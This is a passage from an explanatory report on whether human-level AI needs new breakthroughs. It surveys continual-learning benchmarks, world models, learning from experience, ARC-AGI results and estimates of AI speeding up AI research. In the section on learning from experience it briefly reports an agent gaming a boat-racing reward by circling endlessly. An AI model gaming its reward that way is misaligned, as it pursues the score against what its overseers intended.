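A developer that still has the old data and can test the updated model before release can therefore manage catastrophic forgetting, but this is much harder for an agent that has to learn from one customer's work in a single afternoon.

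### Where to keep what a model learns

With a long context, the developer can put the whole history of the work into the prompt instead of changing the weights, so new experience cannot overwrite an old skill. But the space is limited, and the standard design compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation for those comparisons.

Notes and retrieval store an agent's memory in files. The agent writes down what it has learned, and later it or the surrounding program finds the relevant parts and adds them to the prompt. The files can grow almost without limit, but the agent must decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Agents can also still forget when their weights stay fixed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents as developers gave them more tools, written skills and specialist helpers. Agents sometimes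 failed at tasks they had previously solved, and in the worst case the measure of retained performance fell by 34.7%.

Updating the weights during use could store skills that are hard to put into words, the kind Patel's saxophone students would need. It also brings back catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could already answer before the training. After ordinary training, its score fell by 89%. They also tried a model with a large table of memory slots, updating only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. This model learned as many new facts, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

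Changing the weights would cause practical problems even if it didn't cause forgetting. A company would need separate weights for each customer, or some way to stop one customer's secrets from reaching another. Safety tests before release would also be less informative, since a model could acquire dangerous abilities afterwards.

A fourth approach builds the trade-off into the model's design. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes a model whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts absorb what the model has just read, while the slow ones change rarely and protect older knowledge. The model, Hope, did better than standard designs on language tests, but the tested versions had at most 1.3 billion parameters, a small fraction of a frontier model's size.

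If a big idea is missing, it most likely involves weight updates or memory that works at several speeds. The 2026 tests mostly cover long contexts and notes, because current products use those.

### Tests with and without experience

A rising score does not prove that a system is learning, because later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running the same system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh each time. They report

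gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

so a system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher score for using fewer. An agent that remembers the quirks should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the database's layout changes, and the agent has to unlearn some of what it knows.

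The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory, just the full history in its prompt. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system that keeps a growing list of lessons, gained 8.6% running on GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system. However, one dedicated memory system, Mem0, did as well as the full history when both ran on GPT-5.4. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback, and notes could preserve the mistake.

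The 25.4% is measured against a perfect score, not against what a person would learn. The best system clearly improved at predicting sales and tracking radio signals but barely improved at poker or at working in an unfamiliar codebase, a task close to the calendar engineer's problem. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights.

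Models look more capable in longer runs. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in science, software, office work and other fields, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours with regular feedback. On 17 of the tasks, *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the best short attempts 36.1, so the advantage of longer runs did not come only from having more chances to get lucky.

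Some of that 6.9-point advantage may not be learning in the usual sense. The continuous run kept the agent's unfinished work as well as its experience, and anyone does better by continuing a half-built program than by starting again. A larger context also helped. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one, even though it could save files in both cases.

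Opus 4.8 made most of its progress early, averaging 39.0 points over all 134 tasks after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. Newer models make progress faster. On 18 tasks where models began at about the same level, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, so it cannot detect forgetting. These runs also don't test whether an agent that has spent 12 hours on one task is any better at the next.

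### Practice at a board game

The evidence that has changed most comes from Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it because models were unlikely to have memorized it. The section Epoch AI uses takes an experienced person two to four hours to play.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 plays. The models could take notes and had been told that only the last fifth of the plays would count, so they had plenty of time to experiment. Yet they mostly kept building the same type of deck, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. They also wasted cards, which serve as both health and time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 points of damage per round,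 compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide by an experienced player helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

At that point the human comparison was one experienced player's memory of a near-perfect game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the proper baseline that followed. Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch recruited 15 people through its benchmark creators' contacts and paid them to play up to ten times using a text interface like the models'. Two dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

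Epoch also began to measure learning directly. It compares a model's best score in the last two plays of a ten-play run with its best score in a separate two-play run, where the model has to do well immediately. At the end of July, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative.

On 7 October Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a player finds one trick. Without the card, models still improved somewhat with practice. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten plays than after two, and other frontier models completed two or three more.

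Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* goes further, reporting that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. The result is very recent, as Google released Neon only on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The claim that these models are the first seems inconsistent with Opus 5.5's five extra objectives, unless that gain depended on the particular version of the test.

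The comparison with people rests on 13 players, and Epoch measured their learning differently, as the improvement from their first two plays to their last two. Since the early plays did not count, people may have tried less hard to score in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. But some had played the game before, which left them less to learn, and 13 players are too few to show which bias is larger. "Almost as much as humans" reasonably describes the results from ten plays of one game, but those results are weak evidence about learning in general.

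It is still a major change in five months, and the models did it without a new kind of memory. They had only their notes and the summaries that replace older text when the prompt fills up. This supports Amodei's argument, because better models made better use of the same notes. But it does not show that size alone made them better, because developers may have trained them specifically to take and use notes.

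### Whether notes in a file count as learning

Human-level AI is a matter of performance, and an employer doesn't care whether a skill is in the weights or in a file. If an agent does better work because of what happened last week, and still does its older work as well as before, the agent and its files together have learned something. By that standard, the models in the board game did learn, despite the objection that the models themselves haven't changed and would lose the skill if the file were deleted.

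Patel's saxophone example raises a better objection, that some skills can't be written down as notes. An experienced editor can often tell that a paragraph is wrong before being able to say why. Notes also need upkeep. Generality Labs, which audited the board-game test for Epoch in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Letting models play 18 times instead of ten made little difference, and Epoch dropped the longer runs in September. The newest models may do better, but a system whose learning levels off after ten games is very different from an employee who is still improving after two years.

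The experiments show that models can learn from experience to some degree, which it was still reasonable to deny in July. The more modest claim, that models cannot build up expertise over months as people do, has not been tested, because the longest of these experiments lasted days.

A fair test would give an agent and several new employees the same job at one company for six months. Every few weeks, researchers would compare the agent with a fresh copy that had none of its notes, and check whether the agent could still do its earlier work. If the agent's lead over the copy kept growing about as fast as the employees improved, continual learning would probably not be one of Hassabis's missing ideas. If the lead stopped growing after the first week, even with better models and longer contexts, the case for a new kind of memory would be strong.

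## The case that a different kind of system is needed

Some researchers think language models are the wrong foundation, even with better memory. Yann LeCun wants AI to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. David Silver and Richard Sutton want it to learn from the results of its own actions. Gary Marcus and François Chollet want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols or programs. LeCun's and Silver's new companies have each raised more than $1 billion, according to Transformer's overview of the field, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Neither company has announced a product.

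### Predicting states instead of words or pixels

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. In late 2025 he left to start AMI Labs, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end. His main reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. That comparison probably overstates the importance of sight, since much of what people see is repetitive and people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone. But blind children still interact with the physical world by pushing, dropping and climbing on things, which a language model doesn't do in pretraining.

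A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. LeCun's version is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is hopeless and rarely useful. JEPA instead predicts an abstract description of the scene, called a state. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a Meta project that LeCun worked on, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video:

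1. They hid parts of each clip. An encoder turned the visible parts into a large set of numbers, the state.
2. A predictor estimated the state of the hidden parts from those numbers.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computed the state of the full clip. Training then adjusted the encoder and predictor to bring the estimate closer to it.

Training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping details that the predictor can't anticipate, so the encoder tends to lose them. The encoder could also give every clip the same state, which would make every prediction correct but the model useless. The separate copy helps prevent this, because training can't directly adjust it to match the predictions. An abstract state can still be large. V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers to represent a single frame, which is more than the number of pixel values in the frame.

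To plan, the system also needs to predict what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's movements. Someone then gives the robot a picture of the goal, and it looks for the action that minimizes

distance = |P(s, a) − g|

where s is the current state, a is a possible action, P(s, a) is the predicted state after that action and g is the state of the goal picture. The program tries 800 random actions, draws new ones close to the best of them, and does this ten times over. The robot carries out the winning action, takes another look and plans again.

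### From robot arms to AMI Labs

Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories absent from its training data and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure below is an average of ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
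| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The percentages are rough because there were so few trials. For example, picking up and placing a cup succeeded more often than grasping one, even though it requires a grasp. Still, V-JEPA 2 did clearly better than Octo overall, and it was trained on far fewer robot recordings.

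The experiment also tested LeCun's preference for predicting states rather than pixels. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. The Cosmos planner never picked up and placed either object.

However, the robot had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead. Longer plans are harder because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate. LeCun has long criticized language models for accumulating errors in the same way, one token at a time.

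*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports progress on longer tasks with a newer JEPA that learns to predict and to choose actions together. Its success rate was 46.2% on long visual planning tasks, up from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs, and 89.7% on tasks with a lot of object contact, up from 28.6%. On tasks where the robot learns by copying demonstrations, it was only competitive with established methods.

AMI Labs itself has shown little. It raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* reports that it is working with the healthcare company Nabla. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

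World Labs, the company of the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has more results to show, but its approach is nearly the opposite of LeCun's. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. It can make up the back of a building from one photograph, and it can usually reconstruct a real place faithfully from two or three. Atlas is a transformer, the same basic design as a language model, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more training compute, so it is an example of scaling with different data. A convincing picture also need not obey physics. According to Transformer, World Labs has written that one of its earlier video models shows what a viewer would see, "not what is".

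The argument about human-level AI concerns cognitive work, so better robots would not settle it. LeCun needs a result outside robotics. Suppose a JEPA system and a language-model agent, with similar compute, had to reschedule a hospital ward they had never seen, using only its records and a final goal. If the JEPA system better predicted the consequences of its changes over several weeks, that would favor LeCun's design. No one has published a result close to this.

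### Whether language models already have world models

LeCun's case would be weaker if text alone could give a model a usable picture of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They trained a separate network, called a probe, to read the position from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also altered the activity to represent the same position with one disc flipped. The model then mostly proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had formed a representation of the board and was using it.

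Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024, when they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The models gave a legal next turn nearly every time. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from those turns included streets that do not exist and impossible flyovers. Closing 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of one model from nearly 100% to 67%.

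The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Othello model had learned from random games, and Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random routes through New York handled detours much better than models trained on efficient routes, which rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. Supporters of scaling can conclude that varied data produces better maps, while sceptics can point out that data is often scarcest for the real-life situations that matter most.

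In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another model on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned the law of gravity behind them. When the researchers trained it further to output the forces involved, its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

These were all small models, each trained on one kind of data. Frontier models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks, and they can write down a law of gravity when a problem requires one. So the experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model, but not that large language models lack one.

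### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people know. A model trained on the writing of a thousand years ago might explain the world in religious terms, and one trained on the writing of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Either model would have to act on the world and observe the results to find out where its sources were wrong. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously from such experience throughout their lives, with rewards that come from the environment instead of from people's opinions of their answers.

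Their precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. A neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network's first choice. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of each game. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

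Chess is unusually well suited to this method because a computer can play a game in seconds and the rules determine who won. If an agent running a business had to wait a week to see the result of each decision, 44 million decisions would take it more than 800,000 years. A million copies could make that many in under a year, but there are not a million identical businesses for them to practice on. A good world model would help by letting an agent try out most of its decisions in simulation. AlphaZero's successor MuZero did this in games without being given the rules, by learning a model that predicted rewards and good moves instead of the board.

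Outside games, someone also has to decide what counts as success. Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards from things an agent can measure, which might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked for someone who wants to get fitter. A second network would combine the measurements into a score and adjust the combination when the user was unhappy with the results. Without such corrections, an agent can raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. That failure was easy to see, but the side effects of a bad hospital policy may take years to appear.

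LeCun's planner has a similar weakness. He has said that his kind of world model can do nothing except accomplish the goals people give it (VentureBeat), which is reassuring only if the goals cover everything that matters. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks language models may be safer than agents that learn only from experience, because language models start with something close to ordinary human values, which they learn from human writing.

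Silver left DeepMind in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build such agents without imitating human data. The laboratories have adopted part of the idea by training language models with reinforcement learning. Those models have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so a system that starts from human text can go beyond it in mathematics. Silver and Sutton could fairly credit much of this success to trial and error, but that supports adding experience to a language model, not Ineffable's bet that agents will do better without the human data.

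A direct test of Silver's view would compare two agents in a field with no perfect simulator, such as making new materials in an automated laboratory. One agent would start with a pretrained language model and the other with no human text, and both would get the same number of experiments. The first agent would almost certainly lead early on, because its training text would have covered some chemistry. Silver's view would gain a lot of support if the second agent overtook the first and kept improving after the first had leveled off.

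### Symbols and programs

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are poor at applying a rule beyond the examples they learned it from. In one of his early demonstrations, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. It copies 1010 correctly but turns 1111 into 1110, because the last digit of every correct answer in training was 0 and nothing it learned about the other digits carries over. A one-line program that sets the output equal to the input doesn't make this mistake, because it uses a variable, a symbol that can stand for any number. Modern language models can copy numbers, but Marcus thinks they still fail in this way on less familiar problems. He wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, variables and models of the world.

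Some of Marcus's recent evidence is weak. *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cites disappointing models from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right first time around". Both companies could have spent their money badly on methods that work elsewhere, and other laboratories' models improved a great deal in the same year.

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A model trained on a million similar problems may do well without much intelligence in this sense. He favors program synthesis, in which a system facing a new problem searches for a short program that explains the examples. The program is an exact rule that the system can check. The search is difficult because 50 possible operations allow about 10^17 programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow each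 step to three likely operations, only about 59,000 would remain.

Pure search can still solve some hard puzzles very cheaply. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

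In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to ordinary professions. They think language models reason deeply in mathematics and programming because those fields already have precise concepts and rules. For medicine or law, they would first build a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relations between them, and then use it to generate exercises for a small specialist model. Another explanation is that a program can check answers in mathematics and code. The two explanations are hard to separate because a formal system usually provides both precise rules and checkable answers.

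The commercial evidence is thin. Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic start-up, said its system had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design.

### What ARC-AGI tests

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses longer chains of rules. People need about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals.

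ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move. The paper that describes it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives each completed level a score of

(h / a)^2

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed and a is the number the AI used. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones teach.

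The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. Many people would therefore score below 100%.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the most recent results below.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
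| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach". The ARC Prize Foundation also expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Within six months, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

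### The sceptics' response

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, the program around the model. The foundation had warned about this in March. With a harness built by researchers who had seen a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The adapted setup, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had already found that these settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with them, while no model on the official leaderboard had got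 past the first. People also remember why they made their last move, so the adapted setup seems a reasonable test of what a model can do. The best score on the standard setup also grew eightfold between July and September, which the adapted setup cannot explain.

A more serious objection is that the models may have been trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, used the test's color code even though nobody had mentioned the code or the test's name. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer could generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them, and high scores would then reflect that training more than efficient learning. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders knew little about how the model worked. Outsiders can't rule out training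 on similar games without seeing the model's training data.

Marcus also felt vindicated by how Astra played. It wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used them to plan. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. These are the kind of symbolic world models Marcus had called for. He still questions how robust the ability is and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

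Astra's notes support Marcus's claim that explicit symbols help, but they weaken the case for a different kind of system, because a language model wrote the symbols. Other results suggest the same. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what they saw and plan with it. Their score of about 99% is for the public games, which are easier, and they reran the weakest games with a second model and kept the better result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Those agents also tested hypotheses about the rules and saved them in files, but Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component.

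The best sign that scale may not be essential is Faisal's report that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The winning system in 2025 had 4 billion parameters and scored 24%, though on a different, private set of puzzles. However, the smaller model was built for one kind of puzzle and is still a long way from a general system.

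To favor a neurosymbolic design over a scaled language model, researchers would have to show that a built-in symbolic part helps with work that has no answer key, and that the advantage lasts as language models get bigger. If the advantage shrinks with each new model, the models are learning to do the symbolic part's work. Researchers cannot settle this with the ARC games, because the games have fixed rules and each has a definite way to win. ARC Prize also does not regard Astra's results as proof of AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should come closer to settling the question because its tasks are meant to require inventing new ideas instead of working out existing rules. ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027.

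## The case that AI will find the breakthroughs itself

If human-level AI requires a new kind of memory or a different kind of system, someone has to invent it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine could do the inventing, because a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The current version of the argument requires only that AI become good at AI research, which is largely writing code and running experiments. It can then look for whatever else human-level AI needs.

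Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Google DeepMind gave a small example in May 2025 when it announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a 23% faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%.

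The argument could be circular. If good research requires the abilities that models lack, such as learning from months of work, AI can't do the research that would supply them. And even if it can, each gain in ability has to be large enough for AI to make the next one.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard formula for research, which also works for AI:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

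A is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much a fixed amount of compute can achieve with them, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The ratio r = λ/β determines what happens to the loop.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI did all of it, better algorithms would let the same chips do more research, so R would grow in proportion to A. The formula then becomes

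growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. Here is what happens when λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 15 years |

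When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take 41 months in total, at which point the formula gives algorithms of infinite quality. This is hyperbolic growth, and it can't last. Genewein and colleagues note that in natural systems, some friction usually slows such growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the friction would begin for AI research. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress continues, but automating research speeds it up only temporarily.

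### Estimates of r

If research effort grows steadily, A eventually grows r times as fast as R. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing A's growth rate by R's.

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort grew by only about 7% a year while chips improved by 35%, so r was about 5, although people often cite this result as evidence against recursive improvement. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but they got harder quickly enough to make a loop fade only in the economy as a whole.

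AI software seems to lie in between. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years' worth of progress would happen in less than one year once AI could fully automate the research.

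The range is wide and 1 is well inside it, so the estimates don't show whether the loop would accelerate. They depend partly on what counts as research effort. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same performance falls by two-thirds each year because of better algorithms. If effort doubled every year, r would be 1.6, but if effort includes the compute used for experiments and therefore quadrupled, r would be 0.8. The laboratories don't publish the data that would settle this. Bigger training runs may also account for some of the growth in A. All the estimates come from periods when people did the research, so they may not apply to AI researchers, or to a time when most of the easy improvements are gone.

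### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that a loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design in full. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

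The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

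Other analyses of the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models, and not its unreleased ones, could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

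METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The attribution needs checking because people have produced a speed-up this large without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best public scores on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

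Anthropic meets its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The company had been close for months. In August it publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

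### How much faster the researchers are

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the pace of researchers' work. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year (12 × 12). If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold, which is more than three years of their usual progress. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and compute doesn't speed up, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy improvements are now running out faster.

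Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to agree, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Even accurate measures of speed can mislead, because people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes colleagues redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check.

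Kwa's own estimate is much lower than Cotra's. In the spring, Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If half of a researcher's job is coding and the other half hasn't changed, standard economic assumptions give a speed-up of √8, or 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer or less useful code. Kwa then models research output as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a 2.5-fold speed-up in labor makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If that applies only to algorithms, the arithmetic above gives overall progress about 1.3 times as fast as before.

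Kwa's estimate is for coding alone, several months before METR finished its assessment, and AI helps with other parts of the job too. But the fourfold difference in the implied speed-up still casts some doubt on METR's figure of two, or on the assumption that AI caused most of it.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

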